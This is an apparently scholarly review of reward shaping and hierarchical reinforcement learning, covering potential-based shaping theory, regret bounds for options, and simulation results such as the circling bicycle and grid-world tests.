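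The equivalence explains why a bad potential function does no permanent harm to such a learner, because the function acts as a first guess that experience gradually corrects. It can still slow learning. Citing Koenig and Simmons, Wiewiora warns that initial estimates below the true values can make the search for a goal exponentially long, while estimates that are too high avoid this when actions are deterministic.

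In theory, raising every score by the same constant does not change which policies are best. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko (2025) tried this with neural-network learners and found that it measurably changed how well the shaping worked. This may be because raising all the scores by 10, for example, is like raising all the starting estimates by 10, which makes untried actions more attractive.

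The ideal first guess is the true value function, as Klassen notes. With a discount factor of 0.95, the value of being $k$ steps into the lock is $0.95^{19-k}$, which rises from 0.38 at the start to 1 at step 19. If the expert uses these values as scores, every right action earns exactly zero, including the last one, where the reward of 1 cancels the loss of the score. A wrong action earns −0.02 at the start and −0.64 at step 19, so every mistake is penalized immediately. However, an expert who could write down the true values would already have solved the task.

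### What happens at the end of an episode

The sum of the added rewards depends on the score of the last state, and in a task with episodes this can change the best policy. For example, suppose the lock task has 200 actions per episode, no discounting, and scores that rise by 0.1 per right step, but the open lock has a score of zero. A learner that opens the lock earns 1 in total, because the last action subtracts the 1.9 in added rewards it has collected so far. A learner that runs out of time at step 19 keeps the 1.9. The best policy is therefore to waste time and be at step 19 when the episode ends.

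Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with showing that how end states are treated can change what the learner converges to. The standard solution is to set the score to zero at the end of every episode, however it ends. A learner that runs out of time at step 19 then loses its 1.9, for a total of zero, and one that opens the lock still earns 1. If a program learns the potential function during training, someone has to impose this condition explicitly, because learning may not produce it.

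### Scores that change during learning

An expert may want to correct the scores once training has begun, or have a program learn them. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if the added reward for moving from $s$ at time $t$ to $s'$ at time $t+1$ is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s).$$

The score used for each state is the one it had when the learner arrived there, so the amount added on arrival matches the amount subtracted on departure, and the sum cancels as before. Without this matching, the learner can again gain reward by going in loops. For example, if it gains 0.5 for reaching step 5 and the expert cuts that score to 0.2 before the learner leaves, the learner loses only 0.2 on leaving and keeps the other 0.3.

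Many modern learners store their past moves and train on them again later, which makes the matching harder. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating a stored move. Recomputing only the arrival score breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both scores with the latest potential function gives a valid added reward for that moment, but the learner's problem then changes slightly each time the potential function is revised. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem does not cover how well the learner learns under these changes.

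In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to use changing potentials to let a learner accept any advice. The expert rewards actions that seem good, without having to define a consistent potential. A program turns this advice into a potential function while the learner is learning the task. Because these potentials depend on the action as well as the state, the added reward shifts each action's value by a different amount, and the learner must add the potential back before it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the amount to add back was the initial potential, so setting all initial potentials to zero would remove the need for any correction.

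Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake. The shift depends on the current score, which equals the initial score only at the first step. They tested the method on a grid of four squares with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. The learner never settled on the best policy, even with more exploration.

They then added the current score back, as the mathematics requires. The learner now found the best policy despite the bad advice, but good advice made it slower than no advice. In this method, rewarding an action gives it a negative score. The scores were still falling as the learner learned from the advice, so the correction took away more than the earlier added rewards had given. This discouraged the actions the expert recommended.

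Their solution leaves the reward unchanged. The learner estimates the true values in the ordinary way and separately estimates the long-term value of following the advice. It chooses actions using a mixture of the two, in which the weight on the advice falls steadily to zero. This method recovered from the bad expert, and with good advice it learned faster than an unassisted learner on a 20-by-20 grid and on a pole-balancing task. But the best rate of decline depended on the advice. On the small grid, the experimenters phased out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. The rate is harder to choose without knowing whether the advice is good.

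### Invariance does not settle speed

The theorem holds for every potential function, including one that is backwards. Suppose the lock's score falls by 0.1 with each right step. Each right step before the last then subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and a wrong action adds back everything lost so far. The best policy is still to open the lock, but a learner that avoids losses will stay near the start for a very long time.

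Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, asked how much a potential function can help or hurt a learner that already explores well. For each pair of states, they consider the smallest expected reward a learner must give up to get from one to the other, compared with earning the maximum reward at every step. The largest of these losses is the maximum expected hitting cost, which they use to measure the task's difficulty. They prove a regret bound proportional to this cost for UCRL2, an algorithm that assumes the best about anything it has not tried often enough.

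In the large class of tasks Dai and Walter consider, a potential function can at most halve or double this measure. Raising the score of the destination reduces the reward lost on the outward journey but increases the reward lost on the return journey by the same amount. If the learner loses 10 on the way out and 2 on the way back, it loses 12 on the round trip with any potential function. At best, the expert can even out the losses to 6 in each direction. In general, the direction with the larger loss accounts for at least half of the round-trip loss, which is at least as large as the largest one-way loss before shaping. In their example, with the numbers they suggest, shaping reduces the measure only from 2.2 to 2.1.

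This result is compatible with the lock example, where a score for progress cut the search from about 2.1 million actions to 125, because that comparison was with blind search. UCRL2 already seeks out what it has not tried, so an expert has less to add. Dai and Walter say that shaping might matter more for simpler algorithms. Their result also requires the added reward to keep all rewards within a range known in advance, with a minimum of zero. The lock's score for progress breaks this rule because a wrong action earns less than zero.

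### A value estimate that rules out states

Larger gains are possible if the learner treats the expert's scores as estimates of value, with a known margin of error. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, start from an estimate $\tilde V$ that is within a factor β of the true value:

$$\tilde V(s) \le V^*(s) \le \beta\,\tilde V(s).$$

If β is 1.5 and a state's true value is 30, the expert's estimate may be anything from 20 to 30. Gupta and colleagues add this estimate to UCBVI, an algorithm that gives each action a bonus for being unfamiliar.

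The first is the size of the bonus, which is usually proportional to the length of the episode because a learner without prior knowledge must allow for earning the maximum at every step. Gupta and colleagues make it proportional to the expert's estimate of the state's value instead. In an episode of 200 steps where no state is worth more than 10, and with β at 1.5, this reduces the bonus by a factor of about 13, so the learner spends less time on actions that could never have been worth 200.

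The second change caps the learner's value for each state at $\beta\tilde V(s)$. Suppose the learner must choose between two corridors with doors that lock behind it. The left corridor is worth 40 and the right one 20. With β at 1.5, the cap on the right corridor is at most 30. After a few visits to that door, the learner's estimate for it falls below 40, so the learner stops going there and never has to explore the rooms behind it. If β were 2.5 and $\tilde V$ were exactly correct at 20, the cap would be 50, and the learner could not rule the corridor out without exploring it.

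Gupta and colleagues prove a bound in which only the states left after this pruning count towards the main term. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, regret over $T$ episodes is at most about

$$H \beta \tilde V_{\max} \sqrt{|S_{\text{left}}|\,|A|\,T}$$

plus a term that grows only with the logarithm of $T$. Here $H$ is the length of an episode, $\tilde V_{\max}$ is the expert's highest estimate, $|S_{\text{left}}|$ is the number of states left and $|A|$ is the number of actions. If pruning removes three quarters of the states, the main term halves. The second term can still be large, because the learner needs many visits to reject an action that is only slightly worse than the best one.

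In simulated mazes, the benefit depended on how much of the maze the learner could prune. It was large when the learner started in the middle of a double corridor with the goal at one end, and much smaller in a single corridor with nowhere else to go. Capping the values helped more than scaling the bonuses. Gupta and colleagues produced the estimates by multiplying the true values by random factors, not by asking human experts, so the tests show how much an estimate of known quality helps, but not whether people can supply one.

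Unlike an incorrect potential function, which leaves the best policy unchanged, a cap that is too low can stop the learner from finding that policy. If the expert undervalues the left corridor so badly that its cap is 15, the learner will choose the right one, which is worth 20, because no amount of experience can raise its estimate for the left corridor above the cap. The expert can protect against this by choosing a larger β, but the learner then prunes less. Gupta and colleagues also let the learner try several values of β and favour those that earn the most reward. This worked about as well as knowing β in advance when the expert's estimates were fairly good, and less well as they got worse.

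### A shorter horizon

When rewards come late, a learner has to look far ahead, and the amount of experience it needs grows with that distance. Laud and DeJong (2003), as summarised by Bahrpeyma, attributed the benefit of shaping to fewer decisions between an action and an informative reward. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue that potential-based shaping does not fully exploit this. Even if the scores are the true values, so that looking one step ahead would be enough, the learner cannot detect this. It keeps the original discount factor and still estimates the long-term effects of each action.

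Their method tells it to look less far ahead. The expert supplies a heuristic $h(s)$, a guess at the value of each state, and someone chooses a number λ between 0 and 1. The learner then trains with

$$\text{reward } r + (1-\lambda)\gamma\,h(s') \quad \text{and discount factor } \lambda\gamma.$$

At λ = 1 the learner faces the original task, and at λ = 0 it considers only the next reward and the expert's estimate of how good the next state is. With γ at 0.99, rewards matter over roughly 100 steps, and setting λ to 0.9 shortens this to about 9.

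The price is that the best policy can change. Cheng and colleagues split the learner's shortfall into two parts: regret, which comes from not yet having solved the shorter problem, and bias, which comes from solving that problem instead of the real one. A smaller λ makes the first easier to reduce but can increase the second. If the heuristic is within ε of the true values, after adding any constant, then the bias is at most

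$$\frac{(1-\lambda\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon.$$

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, this bound is about 119ε. If each reward is at most 1, no state's value can exceed 100, so the bound is useless when ε is 1.

A heuristic can do much better than this worst case if it puts the states in the right order. Cheng and colleagues show this on a row of ten cells with two heuristics, one taken from the values of a policy that moves at random and the other from those of a short-sighted policy that earns more from the starting cell. The random policy's values rose and fell in the same places as the true ones, so the learner using them found the best policy even at λ = 0.5. The short-sighted policy's values led the learner to a worse policy at that setting, although it recovered as λ approached 1. On the lock, counting the right steps so far is enough even at λ = 0, since a right action always leads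 to a higher count than a wrong one. But the robot whose score is its straight-line distance to a door would stay pressed against the wall.

Cheng and colleagues therefore increase λ during training, so that the heuristic gradually loses its influence. They also prove that only errors along the best route add to the bias if the heuristic is cautious, meaning that the best available action is always expected to return at least the value the heuristic assigns to the current state. Overestimates off that route do more harm than underestimates, because they can draw the learner towards a dead end.

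By contrast, Gupta and colleagues' cap must never be too low, because the learner uses it to decide what is not worth exploring and could miss the best route. The learner uses Cheng and colleagues' heuristic in place of rewards it has not yet seen, so an estimate that is too high can lead it to expect rewards that do not exist. An expert who wants to err on the safe side therefore has to know how the learner will use the estimates.

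### Rewards for reaching subgoals

Many experts have no estimate for most states and can only name subgoals worth rewarding. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) analyses this case for tasks where the outcome of every action is certain. It measures computation in sweeps of value iteration, a procedure that updates the value of every state at once from the values of its neighbours. With a reward only at the goal, value spreads back one step per sweep, so the number of sweeps needed equals the distance from start to goal. If the learner must pass through all the subgoals in a fixed order, and each carries an equal reward, the number falls to the longest gap between them. In the paper's example, a small maze, it falls from 8 to 3.

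For a 20-step task with subgoals every five steps, the number of sweeps would fall from 20 to 5. This fourfold gain is much smaller than the factor of about 1,700 from three checkpoints on the lock. The checkpoints shorten the learner's search for the reward, whereas value iteration starts with a complete model of the task and doesn't need to search.

When there are several routes to the goal, subgoal rewards can make the learner take a longer one. Suppose the direct route to the goal takes 10 steps, and another route takes 16 steps, with subgoals at steps 5 and 10. Reaching each subgoal or the goal gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.39 and the longer one 1.25. Zhai and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which the learner needs less computation to find a route to the goal, but the route may not be the shortest.

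These results don't require the expert to estimate any values, but they do require that the learner can't reach the same subgoal twice in an episode. The lock's checkpoints meet this condition only if each one gives its reward once and the learner's state records which rewards it has collected. In an extreme example from Zhai and colleagues, the goal gives a reward of 10 and a subgoal gives 100 on every visit. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the subgoal is worth 1,000, so the learner won't leave however much computation it does.

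They also compared rewards in a small version of Pac-Man, where the player wins by eating all the food before a ghost catches it. Food satisfies the condition because the player can eat each pellet only once. After 500 training episodes, a learner rewarded only for the result won 0.1% of its games, and one that also earned 10 per pellet won 57.8%. By 2,500 episodes, the first two learners won 96.0% and 97.9%. A third learner earned 1 for each pellet and 1 for every move it survived, and it could collect the survival reward repeatedly. It concentrated on dodging the ghost and won only 12.9% of its games.

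## What has been proved about splitting a task into subtasks

Reward shaping with a potential function leaves the best policies unchanged, however badly the expert chooses the function, but no such theorem holds for subtasks. Splitting a task stops the learner from trying some policies, which is one reason it can speed up learning, but the best policy may be among them. Anyone proving results about subtasks therefore has to weigh faster learning against what the learner gives up, and not all the proofs compare the learner with the same ideal.

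### Three meanings of "best"

Suppose a learner has to deliver coffee and mail to an office in a long corridor, and each step gives a reward of −1. The learner starts at position 0. The mail room is at 4, the office is at 10, and the coffee machines are at −3 and 6. The best route is to pick up the mail on the way to the farther machine and then carry on to the office, which takes 10 steps.

Now the expert splits the task into fetching the coffee, fetching the mail and going to the office, in that order. The learner can no longer pick up the mail when it first walks past. Its best policy is to get coffee at 6, go back for the mail, and then walk to the office. This policy is hierarchically optimal, meaning that no other policy allowed by the hierarchy can beat it.

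MAXQ guarantees a weaker form of optimality. Dietterich called a policy recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask alone, given the policies of any smaller subtasks it uses. For example, a recursively optimal policy fetches coffee from the nearer machine, even though that machine is in the wrong direction for the rest of the task. Dietterich proved that MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy under standard technical conditions.

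| Standard | Route | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall | Mail at 4, coffee at 6, office at 10 | 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 |
| Hierarchically optimal | Coffee at 6, mail at 4, office at 10 | 6 + 2 + 6 = 14 |
| Recursively optimal | Coffee at −3, mail at 4, office at 10 | 3 + 7 + 6 = 16 |

The expert can shorten the route from 16 steps to 14 by adding a penalty of more than 3 for finishing the coffee subtask at the nearer machine, but this requires knowing what comes after the coffee. No reward inside the subtasks can produce the 10-step route, because their order rules it out.

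Splitting a task into sensibly ordered subtasks can still hurt performance if the environment is unpredictable. *Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, by Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal, studies learners that cannot abandon a subgoal halfway. If a door opens onto a shortcut while such a learner is heading elsewhere, the learner has to finish its current subtask before it can use the shortcut.

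### The price of the restriction

Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, separated the cost of learning from the cost of the restriction. Let $M$ be the original task and $M_O$ the shortened task, in which the learner chooses among options instead of actions. After $n$ options, which together took $T_n$ actions, the regret $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\Delta(M, T_n) = \Delta(M_O, n) + T_n\big(\rho^*(M) - \rho^*(M_O)\big).$$

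Here $\rho^*$ is the highest long-run average reward per action that any policy can achieve. The result follows because a learner that has collected a total reward of $R$ has regret $T_n\rho^*(M) - R$ in the original task and $T_n\rho^*(M_O) - R$ in the shortened one, and the last term is the difference between these.

If each delivery in the corridor earns 1 and puts the learner back at position 0, then, ignoring step penalties, the best policy overall earns 1/10 per action and the best one under the expert's order earns 1/14. The restriction therefore lowers the reward by 1/35 per action, or about 28,600 deliveries over a million actions, even if the learner never makes a mistake.

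The number of deliveries lost to learning usually grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of actions. Suppose that, once training is well under way, an ordinary learner has lost $30\sqrt{T}$ deliveries after $T$ actions, and a learner with the split has lost $10\sqrt{T}$ to learning and $T/35$ to the restriction. The learner with the split has lost fewer deliveries until $20\sqrt{T} = T/35$, which happens at 490,000 actions, and more after that. So a flawed split can be worth using for a short training run, or at the start of a long one if the expert removes it later.

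The expert can also eliminate the loss caused by the restriction by offering the ordinary actions alongside the options, but the learner then has more choices to explore. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) use the same equation to argue for more flexible options. Their high-level policy can mix several hand-written rewards in any proportion instead of choosing one at a time, so it has a better chance of matching the best policy.

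### How long an option should last

Fruit and Lazaric also studied when options reduce regret, the reward lost while learning. They adapted UCRL, the family of optimistic algorithms that Dai and Walter analysed, and compared its regret bound with and without options. They assumed that the options allow the best policy, that the options do not outnumber the ordinary actions, and that no option can run for ever.

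The comparison then depends mainly on how long the options last and how much they increase the task's diameter, which is the average number of actions the fastest policy needs to get between the two states that are farthest apart. If the options multiply the diameter by α, the bound with options is smaller as long as every option lasts more than $(1+\alpha)^2$ actions on average and none is extremely long. This threshold is 4 actions if the options leave the diameter unchanged and 9 if they double it.

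The stopping rule can decide whether this works. Fruit and Lazaric give the example of a square grid, $d$ squares wide, with four options that each keep moving in one direction for up to $m$ steps. Away from the walls, each option is equally likely to stop after any number of steps from 1 to $m$. On a large grid, the ratio of the two bounds is roughly

$$\Big(1 + \frac{2m^2}{d}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{2}{m+1}}.$$

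With $d = 600$ and $m = 10$, this is about 0.57. In the simulations, the actual regret also fell as the options got longer, then rose until it was higher than without options.

According to Fruit and Lazaric, if each option instead moves exactly $m$ steps, the best policy is still available, but the diameter grows by a factor of $1 + m^2$, or 101 for ten-step options. A learner that can only jump ten squares may be unable to reach the square next to it unless it finds the target and a random restart puts it in the right place. With these options, no value of $m$ satisfies their condition.

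Options with no time limit are also a problem. For example, a robot on a slippery floor may slide back to the same spot many times before an option such as "walk to the door" ends. The bound with options then eventually becomes worse than the bound without them. Fruit and Lazaric could not tell whether this is a real weakness of options or only of their proof.

In tasks with episodes of a fixed length, Drappo, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms*, traced the benefit of long options to the smaller number of decisions per episode. A sharper bound comes from Drappo, Restelli and Metelli (2024), in *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states, $O$ options and an average of $d$ decisions per episode, the regret is at most about

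$$H\sqrt{S\,O\,K\,d}.$$

For a learner without options, the number of actions replaces $O$ and $H$ replaces $d$. Suppose there are four options and four actions, episodes last 200 steps, and each option lasts 25 steps. A learner with options makes 8 decisions per episode instead of 200, so its bound is five times smaller.

But this formula leaves out terms that are larger than the main term early in training. With 100 states, they stay larger until about $5 \times 10^{16}$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound explains why fewer decisions help, but it can't be used to predict the result of a training run of realistic length.

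### Learning both levels at once

These results assume that someone has already written the options' policies. If the learner has to learn them itself, the results of the high-level policy's choices change during training. An option that reaches the door half the time early in training may reach it every time later, so choosing that option can change from a bad decision to a good one.

Drappo and colleagues (2023) avoid this by training the options first and then freezing them. The regret bound then grows as $K^{2/3}$, where $K$ is the number of episodes, whereas good ordinary learners achieve $\sqrt{K}$. For a million episodes, these terms are 10,000 and 1,000, so two-stage training has a provable advantage only up to a certain number of episodes.

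The 2024 method alternates between the levels, freezing one while the other learns, and doubles the phase length each time. This brings the growth in regret back to $\sqrt{K}$. However, the bound multiplies the regret at each level by a coefficient that is larger when the current policies rarely visit the situations that matter. If the best policy always goes through a doorway that the current policy reaches once in 1,000 episodes, the coefficient is at least 1,000.

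In the example with 25-step options, if both coefficients are 1, the bound is about 0.29 times the lowest regret that any ordinary learner can guarantee. This advantage disappears once both coefficients reach 3.5. Drappo, Robert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* that these coefficients can grow arbitrarily large.

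The 2024 proof also assumes that the best policy for an option on its own is part of a best policy for the whole task. This usually holds in the taxi task, because the best way to drive somewhere doesn't depend on what happens next. It fails for the coffee subtask, because going to the nearer machine is the best way to get coffee but not the best way to complete the whole task.

### A hundred rooms with the same floor plan

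In July 2026, Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues gave a proof that replaces those coefficients with two conditions on the subtasks (*Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*). They consider tasks such as finding a goal in a building where every room has the same floor plan. Each subtask is to reach a particular door, or the goal, and lasts a fixed number of steps. The learner is told how the rooms connect and which squares correspond across rooms, but not what its actions do.

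The HBPI-UCRL algorithm pools experience from all the rooms to estimate the effect of each action in each square. It uses these estimates to calculate where each subtask is likely to end, and therefore which room comes next, so it doesn't need to learn the moves between rooms separately.

The conditions concern what happens when a subtask's policy is good but not perfect. Let $V$ be a policy's value by the subtask's own reward, $U$ its value by the real reward, and $P$ the probabilities of ending in each state. For every policy π and every best policy π* of the subtask, from any starting state, the proof requires

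$$\|P_\pi - P_{\pi^*}\|_1 \le 2\,|V_\pi - V_{\pi^*}| \quad\text{and}\quad |U_\pi - U_{\pi^*}| \le |V_\pi - V_{\pi^*}|.$$

The expression on the far left adds up, over all end states, how much the two policies differ in their probability of ending there. It is 0 if they end in each state equally often, and 2 if they never end in the same state. So a policy that is nearly the best by the subtask's own reward must also reach each end state with nearly the same probability as the best policy, and collect nearly the same real reward.

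Subtasks that look reasonable can break these conditions. Suppose one exit earns 1 and another earns 0.99. A policy that always takes the second exit is only 0.01 short of the best, but it always ends in a different place, so its end states differ from the best policy's by 2, while the condition allows at most 0.02. Or suppose two policies both reach the door 90% of the time but end in different places when they fail. They have the same value, but their end states can differ by up to 0.2. The condition on real reward fails if two routes to a door are equally good for the subtask but only one passes treasure that the subtask's reward ignores.

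A coffee subtask that gives a reward of 1 at either machine has the same fault, because two optimal policies end in different places. The expert can fix this by writing a separate subtask for each machine, as Jonsson and colleagues do for each door. The high-level policy can then choose the farther machine, which shortens the corridor route from 16 steps to 14.

When both conditions hold and the reward is sparse (at most 1 in total per episode, both in the full task and in each subtask), HBPI-UCRL needs at most about

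$$\frac{S\,A\,H_{\text{high}}^2\,H_{\text{low}}^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes to come within ε of its target. Here $S$ is the number of states in one room, $A$ is the number of actions, $H_{\text{high}}$ is the number of subtasks per episode and $H_{\text{low}}$ is the number of steps in each. The formula ignores logarithmic factors and applies when the required probability of success is very close to 1.

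The bound for BPI-UCRL, a similar algorithm without a hierarchy, uses the number of states in the whole building instead of $S$. With 100 rooms of nine squares each and four actions, BPI-UCRL has to learn about 3,600 combinations of square and action, while HBPI-UCRL has to learn 36, so HBPI-UCRL's bound is 100 times smaller. When rewards are not sparse, the hierarchical bound has an extra factor of $H_{\text{low}}^2$, so with subtasks of 20 steps it is smaller only if there are more than 400 rooms.

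The two algorithms also have different goals. BPI-UCRL's bound is for finding a policy close to the best overall, while HBPI-UCRL's is for getting close to the best sequence of subtasks, with each subtask solved according to its own reward, which Dietterich calls recursive optimality. In the corridor, with a subtask for each machine, HBPI-UCRL would succeed if it found the 14-step route, even though a 10-step route exists.

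Comparing upper bounds does not prove that one algorithm is faster, so Jonsson and colleagues also ran HBPI-UCRL and BPI-UCRL on buildings with 4 to 324 rooms. The number of episodes HBPI-UCRL needed before stopping grew with the square root of the number of rooms, more slowly than in the bound. BPI-UCRL became too slow to run at 121 rooms. For small buildings, HBPI-UCRL took longer than BPI-UCRL to confirm that it had a good policy, although it found one sooner.

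### Repetition and prior knowledge

The factor of 100 depends on the rooms being alike. If all 100 had different floor plans, a learner would have to learn roughly 3,600 combinations with or without subtasks. Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, had already linked the benefits of hierarchy to repeated parts of a task. They proved a bound on regret, averaged over the tasks the learner considers possible beforehand, in which the size of a subtask replaces the size of the whole task.

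Jonsson and colleagues note that the algorithm behind that bound does not learn a hierarchical policy. It uses the knowledge that parts of the task are alike, but is not restricted to a set of subtasks. An expert who can say which rooms are the same may therefore help without imposing a split or ruling out the best policy.

A hierarchy can save much more if it contains the answer to the hardest part of the task. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Chua, Lei and Lee, 2021) describes a task in which the learner must find one special leaf of a tree. Every other leaf gives it a 50% chance of reaching a state where it can earn a reward, and the special leaf gives it a slightly higher chance. A learner that knows the hierarchy knows which leaf is special and only has to find out which final action earns the reward. In at least one version of the task, the regret of a learner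 without this knowledge is larger by a factor that grows exponentially with the depth of the tree and is roughly 1,000 at a depth of about 20.

In this case, most of the saving comes from the knowledge given to the learner, as it does when an expert writes the lock's combination into four options. Chua and colleagues instead have their learner work out the hierarchy from earlier, related tasks, which also takes experience. They prove that this requires less experience than studying every state and action in every task, if the earlier tasks reveal all the exits between parts of the environment.

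### A lower bound that seems to disagree

A lower bound gives the number of episodes that any algorithm must need on at least one task. In 2023, Robert and colleagues proved one for learners that train both levels together. If $R$ is the number of rooms and $G$ is the number of subgoals, part of it says that the learner needs at least about

$$\frac{R\,G\,H_{\text{high}}^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. This grows with the number of rooms, while the bound for HBPI-UCRL does not, except through the number of subtasks per episode. With 1,000 rooms of nine squares, four actions, four subgoals and subtasks of 10 steps, the lower bound is $4{,}000\,H_{\text{high}}^2/\varepsilon^2$, and HBPI-UCRL's upper bound is $3{,}600\,H_{\text{high}}^2/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring constants, the algorithm would need fewer episodes than any algorithm can.

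Jonsson and colleagues attribute the inconsistency between the results to different assumptions. They believe this part of the lower bound applies only if the learner has to find out by trial where each subgoal leads from each room. HBPI-UCRL can calculate this from its map of the building and what it has learned about a single floor plan. Another part of the lower bound grows with the number of subgoals because it doesn't assume that actions have the same effects in every subtask.

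According to the 2025 paper, which Robert also co-wrote, the lower bound need not apply when rewards are sparse and the learner knows which room each subgoal leads to. The expert may not have to supply this knowledge. Drappo and colleagues note that if completing a subgoal always leads to the same room, the learner can find out which room by completing it once.

### Neural networks and subtasks that interfere

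All of these bounds depend on the number of states, and the algorithms keep a table with separate estimates for each state. A robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so it needs a neural network to generalise between images. If several subtasks share a network, training on one can worsen the policy for another. The proofs don't cover this problem, because changing one entry in a table doesn't affect the others.

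One subtask can also interfere with another by changing the environment. Suppose a taxi has two equally quick routes to a passenger, and one uses more fuel. If the state includes the fuel level, the two routes end in different states, which violates Jonsson and colleagues' condition on endings. If the state omits the fuel level, as in Dietterich's fuel example, the same action can work on one trip and fail on the next, which violates the assumption that actions have the same effects in every subtask.

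Every example that Jonsson and colleagues know to satisfy their conditions has subtasks whose best policies always end in one particular state. They leave open whether learning with a hierarchy is efficient only for such subtasks or also under other conditions.

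## Simulation experiments with hand-written rewards

An expert cannot use the proofs about added rewards to predict how much time a particular reward will save on a particular task. In simulation experiments, the time saved varies greatly from one task to the next.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle had to stay upright and also reach a goal. Staying upright needed no added reward. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes a learner whose only feedback was a penalty for falling over. It observed how far the bicycle was leaning, how that lean was changing, and the position and speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. Across 40 learners, the bicycle fell about 500 times on average before the learner could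 balance it.

A penalty for falling is much easier to learn from than the reward for opening the lock, because every early attempt ends in a fall. In *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm*, Martin (2004) reports that a rider who does nothing falls over after 1.74 seconds on average.

A learner that can barely balance a bicycle rarely reaches a distant goal, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards the goal, but no penalty for riding away. By their own account, which Klassen quotes, the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. A reward based on a potential function would have subtracted that reward as the bicycle rode away.

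Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that Randløv and Alstrøm tuned their reward by hand to trade off keeping the bicycle balanced against steering it towards the goal. Martin, citing Randløv's later work, reports that the learner took 1,700 attempts to ride stably and 4,200 to reach the goal for the first time. Even trained learners tended to ride in circles that drifted towards the goal, covering about 7 km to reach a point 1 km away.

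Martin also found that the task was easier than these figures suggest. He generated 100,000 random policies, each a simple weighted sum of the bicycle's state variables, and tested each one 30 times. Of these, 549 reached the goal every time, with a median route of only 1,009 metres, so a random search would find a policy that works after about 180 tries on average. Random actions almost never take the bicycle to the goal. A learner that explores that way can hardly solve the task without an expert's reward, but the task may be easy for a learner that searches among policies instead.

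### The grid tests of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell tested their potential functions on a square grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each move cost 1. It went in the chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They scored each square by estimating how many moves it was from the goal:

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{\text{distance to the goal}}{0.8}.$$

The distance counts horizontal and vertical steps, and dividing by 0.8 allows for moves that go astray. On a 10-by-10 grid, for example, the start is 18 steps from the goal, so its score is −22.5. Each step closer raises the score by 1.25, which leaves a net reward of 0.25 after the penalty of 1 for each move. A step away gives a net reward of −2.25. Ng and colleagues also tested a version with all the scores halved, as an expert who underestimated every distance might supply.

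In a second test, the learner had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The score here depended only on the number of flags collected, $n$, and a rough estimate $t$ of the number of steps to the goal:

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t.$$

If $t$ is 40, the score starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. Someone who knows the order of the subgoals and the rough length of the task can write this function without knowing where the flags are. The function treats the stages as equally long. Ng and colleagues compared it with a more finely tuned estimate.

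Laud says these tests showed faster learning but did not establish which potential functions speed learning up and which delay it. In Laud's own grid experiments, rewards for subgoals became less effective as the expert's knowledge became less accurate. When moves are partly random and the subgoals are far apart, even a learner following the best policy often fails to go straight from one subgoal to the next.

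Laud also trained a simulated two-legged walker, using an added reward that the program adjusted during training. After 10,000 episodes, the walker averaged more than 10 metres with this reward and less than 8 without it. With the added reward, it took less than 2,000 episodes to beat the best result achieved without it. To get these results, Laud had to divide the added reward by four, because at full size one unlucky outcome could make a good action look bad enough to disrupt learning.

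### Easy and hard versions of one task

A larger comparison shows how much the benefit depends on the task. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) mainly studied rewards written by language models, but they also tested hand-written rewards with carefully tuned bonuses. Nine of their 13 tasks were grid worlds in which the learner sees only nearby squares. They trained PPO, the widely used algorithm that failed on the harder lock, for 3,000 episodes. The table gives success rates over the last 100 episodes for seven of these tasks, averaged over ten runs.

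| Task | Original reward only | With hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key, open a door, reach the goal (5 × 5 grid) | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| The same task (8 × 8 grid) | 2.3% | 100.0% |
| Fetch a key, open a door, pick up a box | 0.1% | 18.9% |
| Find a key and use it in a corridor | 11.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a room through a gap in lava | 64.4% | 63.1% |
| Find the goal among four rooms | 27.2% | 17.7% |
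| Pass through six rooms | 0.0% | 0.0% |

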